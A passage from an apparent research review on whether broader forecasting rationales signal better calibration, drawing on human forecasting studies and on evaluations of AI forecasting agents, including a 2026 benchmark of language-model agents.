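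Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, propose that irrelevant facts moderate a prediction by making the person seem a worse fit for the category, rather than by simply watering down the evidence. They conclude from two experiments that such facts can also leave the prediction unchanged or make it more extreme, depending on how typical the facts are of the category. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* used simple perceptual stimuli and disputes that people combine evidence badly at all. So adding irrelevant facts probably makes forecasts more moderate in some cases, but it doesn't always do so.

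When dilution occurs, it can improve calibration by accident. If events that a forecaster rates at 80% happen 70% of the time, irrelevant details that lower the forecast to 70% will make it calibrated. If the 80% was right, the same details will make the forecaster underconfident. Dilution would also reduce refinement, because some rationales will contain more padding than others. A 70% diluted from strong evidence would fall into the same group as a 70% that reflects weak evidence, so the forecasts would separate events less well. Refinement wouldn't change if dilution affected every forecast equally, because the same events would still share a stated probability.

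### Spelling out scenarios

Another way to broaden a rationale is to describe several ways in which the event could come about. This can raise its judged probability without any new evidence. Tversky and Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994), where they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis A, when the alternative is B, is

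s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Support is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Breaking a description into specific possibilities, called unpacking, generally increases its total support. Suppose "a cut" and "no cut" in interest rates each have a support of 2, so the judged probability of a cut is 2 out of 4, or 50%. A forecaster then thinks of three routes to a cut, each with a support of 1: inflation falls again, a large bank fails, or unemployment jumps. The support for a cut rises to 3, and its probability to 3 out of 5, or 60%. If the forecaster instead unpacks "no cut" in the same way, the probability of a cut falls to 40%.

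Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named three diagnoses the short list had left under "none of the above". On the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. The effect appeared even though the researchers had told all the doctors that their probabilities should add up to 100%.

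When people judge each possibility separately, their probabilities can add up to far more than 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. When medical students judged two outcomes, survival and death in hospital, the averages added up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory implies. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the total for two outcomes can also be above or below 100%, so support theory's original equation needs some adjustment.

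Whether considering more scenarios reduces overconfidence depends on which outcome they support. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis could reduce overconfidence, which fits the benefit of considering contrary reasons. Listing only ways the favoured outcome could happen should increase it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that scenario exercises could worsen the judgements even of "foxes", open-minded experts who were otherwise less prone to overconfidence. People who find almost any story plausible may give too much probability to too many of them.

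### Struggling to find counterarguments

Even if one contrary reason helps, listing ten can work less well than listing two, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and most also learned who had supposedly won. Some then listed two or ten ways the other side could have won. The students then estimated the probability they would have given to the actual result had they not known it.

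Students who didn't know the result of the war gave either side a 48% chance on average. Those who knew it and listed nothing said 58%. Listing two alternatives lowered the figure to 54%, not a significant improvement, but listing ten raised it to 68%. Students found it hard to think of ten, and the researchers believe they took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently.

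*Integrating Temporal Biases* extends the result to judgments about a real exam, including some that students made before taking it. Listing twelve ways to fail had the same effect as listing three ways to succeed. But Sanna was the lead author of both papers, and there are serious concerns about some of his other work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports that he left the University of Michigan after another scientist found his data statistically implausible. These concerns are a reason to put little weight on the two papers without replications by other teams, although they don't show that anything is wrong with either paper.

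The mechanism may not apply to language models, because it depends on a feeling of difficulty and a model can write ten counterarguments about as easily as two. A more likely problem is that some of the ten will be weak, and a model might take their weakness as evidence for its original answer.

### Hard questions as a common cause

Breadth can also correlate with poor calibration without affecting the forecast, because hard questions may lead to both. Forecasters may raise more considerations when a question is hard, and *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that people tend to be more overconfident when accurate judgments are difficult.

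Differences in question difficulty can hide a real benefit of broad reasoning. Suppose a model makes 800 forecasts of 80%, and broad reasoning raises the share of predicted events that happen by five percentage points, on both easy and hard questions. Suppose also that the model mostly reasons narrowly about easy questions and broadly about hard ones.

| | Narrow reasoning | Broad reasoning |
|---|---|---|
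| Easy questions | 75% of 300 events happen | 80% of 100 events happen |
| Hard questions | 60% of 100 events happen | 65% of 300 events happen |
| All questions | 71.25% of 400 events happen | 68.75% of 400 events happen |

A reader who ignored difficulty would trust the narrow forecasts more, although the broad ones are better calibrated on both easy and hard questions. That would be the right choice for a reader who cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. Breadth would still help that reader judge calibration, but broader reasoning would be a sign of worse calibration, the opposite of the hypothesis.

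Difficulty could also bias the comparison the other way. A forecaster who recognises a hard question may write more and stay close to 50%, which is another reason to compare only forecasts with similar stated probabilities. Heavy news coverage may also supply more considerations while making the event easier to predict. Researchers who control for difficulty should measure it before the outcome is known, for example by how much other forecasters disagree. If they classify questions as hard because most forecasts turned out wrong, the hard group will look overconfident almost by definition.

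### What each mechanism predicts

It is useful to compare the 80% forecasts a model makes after narrow reasoning with those it makes after broad reasoning. If the model is overconfident when its reasoning is narrow, fewer than 80% of the narrowly reasoned forecasts will come true.

| What the extra considerations do | A broad 80% should come true |
|---|---|
| Correct one-sided recall | More often than a narrow 80% |
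| Cancel errors through averaging | More often |
| Count the same evidence again | Less often |
| Dilute good evidence with irrelevant details | More often, perhaps more than 80% of the time |
| Unpack routes to the event | Less often |
| Unpack ways the event could fail to happen | More often |
| Backfire because counterarguments are hard to find | Less often |
| Reflect the difficulty of the question | Less often |

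The human evidence is probably strongest for the benefit of contrary reasons and for the effects of unpacking. But several of these mechanisms can operate in the same rationale, and a total count of considerations doesn't separate them. Suppose two models both forecast 80%, and one then adds three objections based on separate evidence while the other adds three supporting reasons from the same news story. Both counts rise by three, but the first model's 80% has become more trustworthy and the second's less so. A correlation near zero between breadth and calibration could therefore mean that breadth has no effect, or that strong effects in opposite directions have cancelled out. Counting supporting and contrary considerations separately would help distinguish these possibilities, because double counting should appear mainly among the supporting ones and the correction of one-sided recall mainly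 among the contrary ones.

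## What human forecasters' rationales show

Most research on human forecasting measures accuracy, but Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) links a broad way of thinking to calibration itself. Later researchers had far more written rationales and much better tools for analyzing them, but they mostly didn't measure calibration separately, so the evidence on calibration still depends heavily on Tetlock's result.

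### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock asked political professionals to give probabilities, as of 1988, for events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or a coup would remove Gorbachev. Mellers and colleagues recount that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, says that knowing a subject well raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

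Thinking style did separate the better experts from the worse ones. Foxes, who combine many smaller ideas, were more likely than hedgehogs, who have one big idea, to see the case for opposing outcomes. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the foxes' style as flexible, adaptive and tentative. Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination (also called refinement).

Tetlock's foxes did better than his hedgehogs on both calibration and refinement, so they can't have gained their calibration merely by giving vaguer probabilities. In an invented example, half of a set of events happen. A hedgehog gives 90% to half the events and 10% to the rest, and these happen 70% and 30% of the time. The calibration error and the refinement are both 0.04, and the Brier score is 0.25. Saying 50% every time would make the hedgehog perfectly calibrated, but refinement would fall to zero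 and the Brier score would stay at 0.25. A fox who says 80% and 20%, and gets both frequencies right, has no calibration error, a refinement of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.16.

The finding has been hard to reproduce in forecasting tournaments. Mellers and colleagues asked their 743 forecasters one question about whether they were more like foxes or hedgehogs. Neither the answers nor a test of need for closure, the wish to reach conclusions quickly and avoid ambiguity, significantly predicted accuracy. A seven-item test of actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's own prior beliefs, did predict accuracy, but the correlation was only .10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Working in a team had a correlation of .30 with accuracy.

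This is a weak test of Tetlock's result, though. One self-rating is a crude measure of how someone thinks, and the outcome was the Brier score, which could hide a difference in calibration. People may also report their own methods inaccurately. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that the ticks correlated with accuracy at .15, while their classifier's reading of the rationales correlated at .33. The two measures were supposed to capture the same habit, but they correlated with each other at only .29. This gives some reason to prefer measures based on the rationales to forecasters' reports of their own methods.

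### Conflicting reasons and agreeing reasons

*What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022), the published version of that research, comes closest to comparing different kinds of breadth. Its two analyses use AutoIC's complexity scores and the comparison-class classifier.

The smaller analysis used the 2019 IARPA tournament, whose forecasters came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They worked alone but could read each other's rationales. After dropping very short rationales and forecasts made when the outcome was almost certain, the researchers had 27,507 rationales by 485 people. They scored each forecast's accuracy by subtracting its Brier score from that of IARPA's consensus forecast on the same day, which removes much of the effect of question difficulty. They then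 averaged each person's accuracy and text scores and correlated the averages.

Word count correlated above .70 with all the other measures in the table below, so the last column gives a rough estimate of what remains after removing the effect of word count. The estimate assumes that each of those correlations was exactly .70.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Estimate with length held constant |
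|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | .20 | .16 |
| Comparison class | .18 | .14 |
| Integrative complexity | .17 | .12 |
| Word count | .12 | – |
| Elaborative complexity | .11 | .04 |

Elaborative complexity, the accumulation of reasons for one conclusion, predicted accuracy no better than word count did, and its correlation with accuracy nearly disappears when length is held constant. Dialectical complexity, the weighing of conflicting perspectives, keeps most of its correlation. The gap between the two would be wider if the measures correlated with length more strongly than .70. In the researchers' own tests, dialectical complexity, integrative complexity and the comparison class all predicted accuracy significantly better than word count, but elaborative complexity didn't. However, the researchers didn't test dialectical against elaborative complexity directly, and even a correlation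 of .20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in accuracy.

The larger analysis covered four years of the Good Judgment Project, with 69,263 forecasts and 1,948 forecaster-years (one person's forecasts in one year). The correlations were higher, at .32 for the comparison class and .28 for both dialectical and integrative complexity. Again, only these three measures had higher correlations than word count. The comparison-class measure got a fairly good test here, because the researchers had trained its classifier on rationales from the other tournament.

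Some of the increase probably comes from how the forecasters worked. These are four of the groups from the fourth year, with accuracy in standard deviations above the average for the same questions:

| Group | Accuracy | Average words per rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | −0.07 | 28.4 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.01 | 45.9 |
| In teams, trained | 0.21 | 53.6 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.39 | 83.2 |

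Team members shared evidence and had to justify their forecasts to each other. That could have made their forecasts better and their rationales more dialectical, even if the rationales had no effect on the forecasts. The 2019 forecasters didn't work in teams, so their lower correlations may better show what a text reveals about its author. The text differences between groups were also modest. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues fitted a model to distinguish rationales by superforecaster teams from those by ordinary trained teams. Given one of each, it would correctly tell which was which 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model gave positive weights to both dialectical complexity (0.09) and elaborative complexity (0.05), so giving several reasons for the same view wasn't a bad sign in every comparison.

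### Why conflict might be more informative

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues had predicted this difference between dialectical and elaborative complexity, based on how each might affect calibration. Conway and colleagues had found in 2020 that people who wrote more dialectically held less confident and less extreme views, while people who wrote more elaboratively held more confident and more extreme ones. Overconfidence is more common than underconfidence in geopolitical forecasting, so a habit that moves probabilities towards the middle should help on average, and one that moves them towards the extremes should hurt.

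Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to events that happen 75% of the time, for an average Brier score of 0.21. If weighing an objection lowers the forecasts to 80%, the score improves to 0.19. If more supporting reasons raise them from 90% to 97%, the score worsens to 0.24. But a forecaster who already said 75% would score slightly worse if an objection lowered the forecasts to 65%. So conflicting reasons should help overconfident forecasters most, and they could harm cautious ones.

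Experiments give this account some support. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues cite Tetlock and Kim (1987) among studies in which interventions that raised integrative complexity also tended to reduce overconfidence. Koriat and colleagues found that writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, while writing a supporting one had almost no effect.

A second possible explanation has more to do with refinement. A forecaster who raises a serious objection has usually looked at more than one source, while several agreeing reasons may all come from the same news story. Dialectical forecasters would then know more and be better at telling which events will happen. The tournament correlations fit both explanations. Separating them would require comparing stated probabilities with outcomes among more and less dialectical forecasters, but the published analyses report only Brier scores.

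### Uncertain language

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They kept 55,099 forecasts with written justifications, made by 2,284 people on 441 yes-or-no questions. They compared the 500 most accurate forecasters with the 500 least accurate, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each had chosen.

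The top group's rationales averaged 69 tokens (words and punctuation marks), against 47 for the bottom group. They used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past and less to the present and future. A classifier also labelled a larger share of their statements as uncertain. "However" (typical of dialectical writing) and "also" (typical of elaborative writing) at the start of a sentence were among the phrases that best identified a top forecaster. Phrases such as "it will be" and "will continue to" were typical of the bottom group.

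These differences were large enough to be somewhat useful for identifying accurate forecasters. A language model trained on the justifications distinguished top-500 from bottom-500 forecasters about 70% of the time. In another test, the researchers used the model to rank people by their first justification alone. Of the 100 people ranked highest, 67% were in the more accurate half of forecasters. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast, which requires waiting for the outcome, gave 62%.

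Zong and colleagues also compared forecasts by the same person, which is rarer. They used notes by 19 financial analysts who had each made at least 100 predictions of companies' earnings per share. Here the result for uncertain language reversed, and an analyst's more accurate predictions came with fewer uncertain statements than their less accurate ones. The researchers suggest that skilled forecasters express more uncertainty than unskilled ones, but that each forecaster is more often right when feeling certain. Analysts who expressed more uncertainty did tend to have smaller errors overall, but the correlation was −.24, which could easily be chance with 19 people.

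The reversal matters for language models because deciding which of one model's forecasts to trust means comparing forecasts from the same forecaster. But it isn't strong evidence about breadth. The analysts predicted amounts without giving probabilities, and the researchers adjusted the errors for differences between analysts but not between companies. Some companies' earnings are harder to predict, and analysts presumably hedge more when writing about those.

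Tentative wording is also a poor proxy for considerations, because a phrase like "earnings may fall" expresses doubt without giving a reason for it. Its relationship to accuracy is inconsistent. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that it correlated with accuracy at .17 in the 2019 tournament and .03 in the Good Judgment Project.

In *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 1,530 predictions from a geopolitical contest, using the language of the rationales, the forecasters' psychological traits and ratings by their peers. The model predicted very well whether new predictions would be correct. This is encouraging for screening forecasts, but the combined result doesn't show how much the text contributed, or how much the range of considerations in it did.

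### Explanation Quality Markers and accuracy

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tested how well their Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs) predict accuracy. They measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the local crowd, the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people. On average, forecasts scored 0.04 worse than the local crowd, and 43% of them beat it. They also calculated each forecaster's average accuracy score over a season.

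They had registered the main comparison in advance. It set the EQM composite against a composite of older text measures, including AutoIC, the comparison-class classifier and counts of various types of word. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| | EQM composite | Older text measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (55,463) | .19 | .06 |
| Forecasters in a season (1,770) | .51 | .39 |

More than 90% of the individual patterns with a clear correlation went in the direction the researchers had predicted. One of the few exceptions was *Wallowing in Uncertainty*, which means complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast. The researchers had expected forecasters who did this more to be less accurate, but they were slightly more accurate (.12).

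GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of the questions from 2011 to 2015, so it might have given higher scores to the rationales of forecasters who turned out to be right. The researchers therefore applied the composite, without refitting it, to a newer experiment whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Forecasters in this experiment gave a range of values for each quantity instead of the probability of an event. The correlations were nearly as high as before, at .16 for 42,809 single forecasts and .46 for 2,221 forecasters.

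That is good evidence that the composite doesn't depend on memory or on one tournament. But the new experiment had only 24 questions, so its thousands of forecasts were not independent tests. If one economic figure came out unexpectedly high, everyone who had leaned towards a high figure would have looked skilful.

### The patterns closest to breadth

The composite combines many patterns, so their individual weights are more informative about breadth than the composite's overall correlations. Each coefficient below is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the other patterns stay the same. Coefficients are comparable only within a column because the two columns use different accuracy scales. A zero means the regression dropped the pattern.

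| Pattern | What it means | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialectical Reasoning* | Acknowledging factors that conflict | 0 | 0 |
| *Elaborative Reasoning* | Acknowledging factors that agree | −0.001 | 0 |
| *Scenario Reasoning* | Exploring several possible futures | 0 | 0 |
| *Actively Open Minded* | Seeking contrary evidence, being willing to change one's mind | 0 | 0.003 |
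| *Confirmation Bias* | Giving evidence only for a favoured outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| *Simplification Bias* | Reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| *Inside View* | Ignoring past cases | 0 | −0.027 |

The patterns that describe breadth get almost no weight, while those that describe narrowness are clearly bad signs. *Simplification Bias* has the largest negative coefficient of any pattern in the forecaster model.

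Dialectical reasoning could still be related to accuracy, because LASSO regression tends to keep one of several overlapping predictors and drop the rest. A rationale that weighs conflicting factors will rarely look simplistic or one-sided, so the negative coefficients could already capture most of the information in *Dialectical Reasoning*. But once a reader knows that a rationale is neither simplistic nor one-sided, knowing that it is dialectical seems to add little information about accuracy.

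The older measures give a similar result. In the forecaster model, AutoIC's dialectical complexity has a coefficient of 0.004, against 0.048 for the comparison class, and elaborative complexity drops out. In the model for single forecasts, all three AutoIC scores drop out. Among the older measures, the use of negations had the strongest correlation with single-forecast accuracy, at just .03, so the correlation for dialectical complexity can't have been stronger than that. This is far below the .28 that Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found for forecaster-years in the same tournament.

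### Averages and single forecasts

Much of that gap is due to luck. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time. No feature of the rationale can predict which score it will get, so the correlation between any feature and the accuracy of a single forecast has to be low. Averaging many forecasts removes most of this noise.

Averaging scores over many forecasts can greatly increase their correlation with a text measure. Suppose differences in skill account for 5% of the variation in single-forecast scores and luck for the other 95%, and a text measure correlates at .6 with skill. The measure's correlation with the score of one forecast is then .6 × √0.05, or about .13. Averaging over 30 forecasts divides the variance due to luck by 30, so skill accounts for 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/30), or 61%, of the variation in average scores.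 The measure's correlation with the average score is .6 × √0.61, or about .47, although its correlation with skill is still .6.

Averaging also makes the text measure more reliable, since one short rationale is a small sample of how someone reasons. Forecasters can improve their season score by updating their forecasts, whereas the single-forecast measure covers only the first one. Some of the .51 may therefore reflect diligence, if people who write careful rationales also return to their questions more often.

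A measure can correlate highly with forecasters' accuracy even when it doesn't predict the accuracy of single forecasts. Word count, for example, correlated at .24 with forecasters' accuracy, when transformed to reduce the influence of very long texts, but at less than .01 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Good forecasters tend to write more, but a longer rationale doesn't appear to indicate a more accurate forecast.

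For the EQM composite, there is some evidence that individual rationales predict forecast accuracy beyond identifying good forecasters. In a season-by-season analysis, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found that a rationale's own score correlated at .16 with the accuracy of its forecast, while a score based on the forecaster's average patterns correlated at .11. If the text only helped identify good forecasters, the average-based score should have correlated at least as strongly. However, GPT-4o was given the stated probability when it scored each rationale, so part of the difference could come from that probability.

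Forecaster-level evidence from humans can help someone choose between two AI models. But deciding whether to trust one model's latest 80% forecast requires evidence about single forecasts, preferably by the same forecaster, and the human correlations at that level are much smaller.

### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

EQM is also most closely related to accuracy at the low end of its scale. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the single forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group were 0.13 worse than the crowd on average, and those in the third group were 0.04 worse. Accuracy then rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern was the same in the newer experiment. Among forecasters, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, but the biggest differences were again at the bottom.

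The scoring method is probably part of the explanation. If the crowd gives 80% to an event that happens, its Brier score is 0.04. A perfect forecast would beat that by only 0.04, while a forecast of 0% would be 0.96 worse. Because forecasts can do much worse than the crowd but only slightly better, there is more variation among the bad forecasts for a measure of reasoning quality to detect.

The other part may be what a general checklist can detect. A reader can easily see that a rationale relies on gut feeling or gives no evidence. Judging whether the evidence in a careful rationale is right, or whether its comparison class suits the case, is much harder because it takes knowledge of the subject. Luck can also easily hide small differences between good forecasts, which would explain why the signal extends further up the scale after averaging.

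If breadth works the same way, going from one consideration to three could matter much more than going from five to ten. A linear correlation would then understate the first difference and overstate the second.

### How much of this is about breadth

The human evidence supports the modest claim that a rationale is a warning sign about the forecast if it ignores the other side or past cases. It gives much less support to trusting a forecast more for each extra consideration. None of these researchers counted distinct considerations, and elaborative complexity, the measure closest to accumulating reasons, was the weakest of the complexity measures.

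The correlations also don't show that broad reasoning causes good forecasts. Intelligence and political knowledge each correlated at .22 with accuracy in Mellers and colleagues' data, and people who know more about a subject have more to write about it. Rationales are also an imperfect record of reasoning, because forecasters leave out reasons that are hard to put into words and sometimes add justifications afterwards.

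A randomised comparison in the EQM study shows that people can learn to write more like good forecasters without a matching improvement in their forecasts. Of 413 forecasters who were new to a season, 214 had received training in probabilistic reasoning and 199 had not. The trained group scored higher on *Statistical Reasoning* and *Fact Based*, among other patterns, even after the researchers controlled for length. They also scored higher on *Dialectical Reasoning*, *Scenario Reasoning* and *Elaborative Reasoning*, but only without that control, so these increases may reflect longer texts. The two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 for the trained group and −0.13 for the untrained). However, the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Mellers and colleagues did find that training improved accuracy.

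There is even less evidence about calibration. Forecasts whose rationales score low have worse Brier scores, but the cause could be either overconfidence or poor refinement, and only overconfidence would be a reason to lower the stated probability. The large penalty for *Extreme Confidence* in the single-forecast model and the research on dialectical writing and confidence both suggest overconfidence. Tetlock's foxes are more direct evidence that broad thinking is associated with better calibration, but no one has shown that counting the reasons in an expert's rationale would have identified the foxes.

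## What the rationales of AI forecasters show

AI forecasters are in some ways easier to study than human ones, because several systems can answer the same thousand questions from the same documents and leave a written record each time. The most detailed comparison so far is *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents. It reports calibration separately from accuracy, which researchers have rarely done for human rationales.

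### Forecasting the past without hindsight

Their benchmark, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), has 1,417 yes-or-no questions about events in the last months of 2025, such as whether Nigeria's university lecturers would go on strike. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write the questions, mostly from news articles. For each question, FutureSearch stored about 10,000 web pages from the time, and an agent can search only those pages. It can therefore forecast late 2025 from a later date without finding the answer, as long as the underlying model's training data ended before October 2025. (Claude Opus 4.7, whose data ran to January 2026, did seem to know too much.)

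The researchers tested agents built on four leading models of early 2026. In a short prompt, they told each agent to research the question, write a brief rationale and give a probability. A typical agent searched or opened pages 10 to 20 times and finished in five or six minutes.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
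| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Grok was the best calibrated of the four models but the least accurate. Calibration error is an average of squared gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, so its square root gives a typical gap, which was about 5 percentage points for Grok and 11 for Gemini. Grok's weakness was refinement, at about half of Opus's. Bosse and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern among older models, where GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the full GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but less accurate.

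Small differences in calibration error can arise by chance. The researchers sort forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. In a group of n forecasts with stated probability p, chance produces a squared gap of about p(1 − p) ÷ n between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Weighted by group size and added over ten groups spread across the scale, these gaps total about 1.7 ÷ 1,417, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score around 0.001. The difference between Grok and Opus could easily be luck, and Grok also failed to answer 117 questions for technical reasons. Grok's lead over Gemini is more likely to be real.

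Calibration also changed when Liptay and colleagues, in another test, gave the same models ready-made research summaries instead of letting them search. Grok's refinement rose from 0.039 to 0.056 and its calibration error from 0.003 to 0.020. GPT-5.4's refinement rose from 0.057 to 0.068 and its calibration error from 0.010 to 0.026. Both models got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but their stated probabilities matched actual frequencies less closely. The researchers don't know why. The result resembles Oskamp's experiment, in which people's confidence grew more than their accuracy as they read more, and it is a reason not to assume that a model with more to consider will be better calibrated.

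### What the best system emphasised

Liptay and colleagues also built a stronger system. On the 1,367 questions used for this comparison, it had a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus, and a calibration error of 0.002, against 0.005. They then looked for differences between its rationales and those of the ordinary agents using CHAMPS KNOW, a ten-part checklist from the Good Judgment Project for training human forecasters.

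Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the ten parts from most to least prominent in each rationale. The table gives the percentage of rationales in which each part ranked in the top three.

| Part of the checklist | Best system | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and protocols of institutions | 63.1 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 55.7 |
| Knowing the power players | 43.2 | 33.6 | 37.4 | 16.4 |
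| Comparison classes | 38.9 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 24.4 |
| Hunting for information | 38.0 | 94.3 | 84.4 | 97.4 |
| Pre- or post-mortem | 37.8 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Selecting the right questions | 28.1 | 39.6 | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 22.6 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 18.9 |
| Other perspectives | 20.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Adjusting and updating | 5.1 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Wildcards | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

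In a pre-mortem, a forecaster considers why the forecast might turn out wrong. The best system gave pre-mortems a prominent place about four times as often as Opus did, and the same was true of other perspectives. Wildcards (unlikely shocks) were rare in all systems but most common in the best one. Liptay and colleagues conclude that the better forecaster differs mainly in its awareness of uncertainty and of the limits of its knowledge.

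The system that most often emphasised how it could be wrong was also the best calibrated. This doesn't show that breadth predicts calibration, because the ranking doesn't measure breadth. A rationale with one consideration and a rationale with ten both produce a list from 1 to 10, and both fill exactly three top places. Each column of the table therefore adds up to 300%, apart from rounding, so one part of the checklist can rise only if another falls.

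Most of the change in which parts rank in the top three comes from the description of the search for information. It ranked there in 94.3% of Opus's rationales and 38.0% of the best system's. That difference opened up 56 of the 72.5 percentage points that the best system gained on other parts. Suppose a rationale gives most space to its search, then to institutional rules, then to past cases, with a pre-mortem in fourth place. Deleting the description of the search would move the pre-mortem into the top three, although the rationale would contain no new consideration. The human forecasters who worked on the study thought the comparison on searching for information was unrealistic, and the researchers left it out of their chart of the results, but it still affects the other ranks.

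Format also complicates the comparison, because the best system writes its rationales to a designed structure and the ordinary agents had no required structure. If the design includes a heading for what could go wrong, a prominent pre-mortem shows mainly that the system followed its template. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the structure probably influenced the ranks.

### Other reasons for good calibration

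The best system's calibration may also have little to do with what it considered. The researchers list ways to improve accuracy that include averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions, and adjusting the final probabilities based on how past forecasts turned out. The last method can reduce calibration error without changing the reasoning. If a system's 80% forecasts have come true 70% of the time, the correction replaces 80% with 70%.

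A plain average of four agent forecasts had a calibration error of 0.007 and a refinement of 0.081, the same refinement as the best system. So the best system's advantage was almost entirely in calibration, which a numerical correction would help. The researchers warn that the system's accuracy and calibration may partly reflect overfitting to these questions.

It isn't clear that pre-mortems would correct these agents' errors. Their calibration curves sag, which probably means that events happened less often than the agents predicted over much of the scale. The older models that Bosse and colleagues tested had the same bias, giving average probabilities between 37% and 42% when only 29% of the events happened. If a forecast is above 50%, say 80%, thinking about how it could be wrong means thinking of ways the event might not happen, which should lower the forecast and reduce the bias. But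 for a forecast below 50%, such as 20%, a pre-mortem suggests ways the event could happen and so raises the forecast, which would make the bias worse.

Another weakness is the small number of systems. The table leaves out Grok, the one agent whose calibration and accuracy clearly diverged, so readers can't check whether its rationales looked more like the best system's or the worst's. Emphasis on pre-mortems ranks the three other ordinary agents in the same order as calibration does, with Opus first, then GPT-5.4, then Gemini. But each of the checklist's ten parts has a one in six chance of matching an order of three, so one or two should match by luck, and only pre-mortems do.

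### What experts found in the failures

Human forecasting experts reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. About half were its worst by Brier score, and the rest were those on which it did worst relative to the better system. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in only 24. They counted an error only if it appeared again when the agent repeated the forecast. They still judged most of the 130 forecasts to be of high quality.

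The agent made some errors because it missed a consideration and others because it weighed one badly. It sometimes showed that an extreme version of an outcome was unlikely and then lowered its probability for a milder version too. Sometimes it reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one. It also relied on base rates after the process behind them had been disrupted. Using a comparison class is usually a good sign in human rationales, but here it contributed to the error.

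Both cases that Liptay and colleagues describe in detail involve rationales that would score highly on a simple count of considerations. In the Nigerian lecturers case, a two-week warning strike had begun just before the period the question covered, and the Opus agent gave a 72% chance of a new strike. Its rationale lists four points in favour, such as the union's announced plan to escalate, and three against, such as progress in the negotiations. No new strike followed. The better system gave 30%, partly because of two points the Opus agent did not consider: the union usually allows the government a few weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike, and universities close for Christmas.

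The other question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and reuse bill that had stalled all year. The agent gave a 30% probability, listing four points in favour and four against, one of which repeats another. The house passed the bill within two weeks. Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and the government wanted an achievement to present there. The agent's 17 searches were about bill numbers and procedure, and its rationale never mentions the summit.

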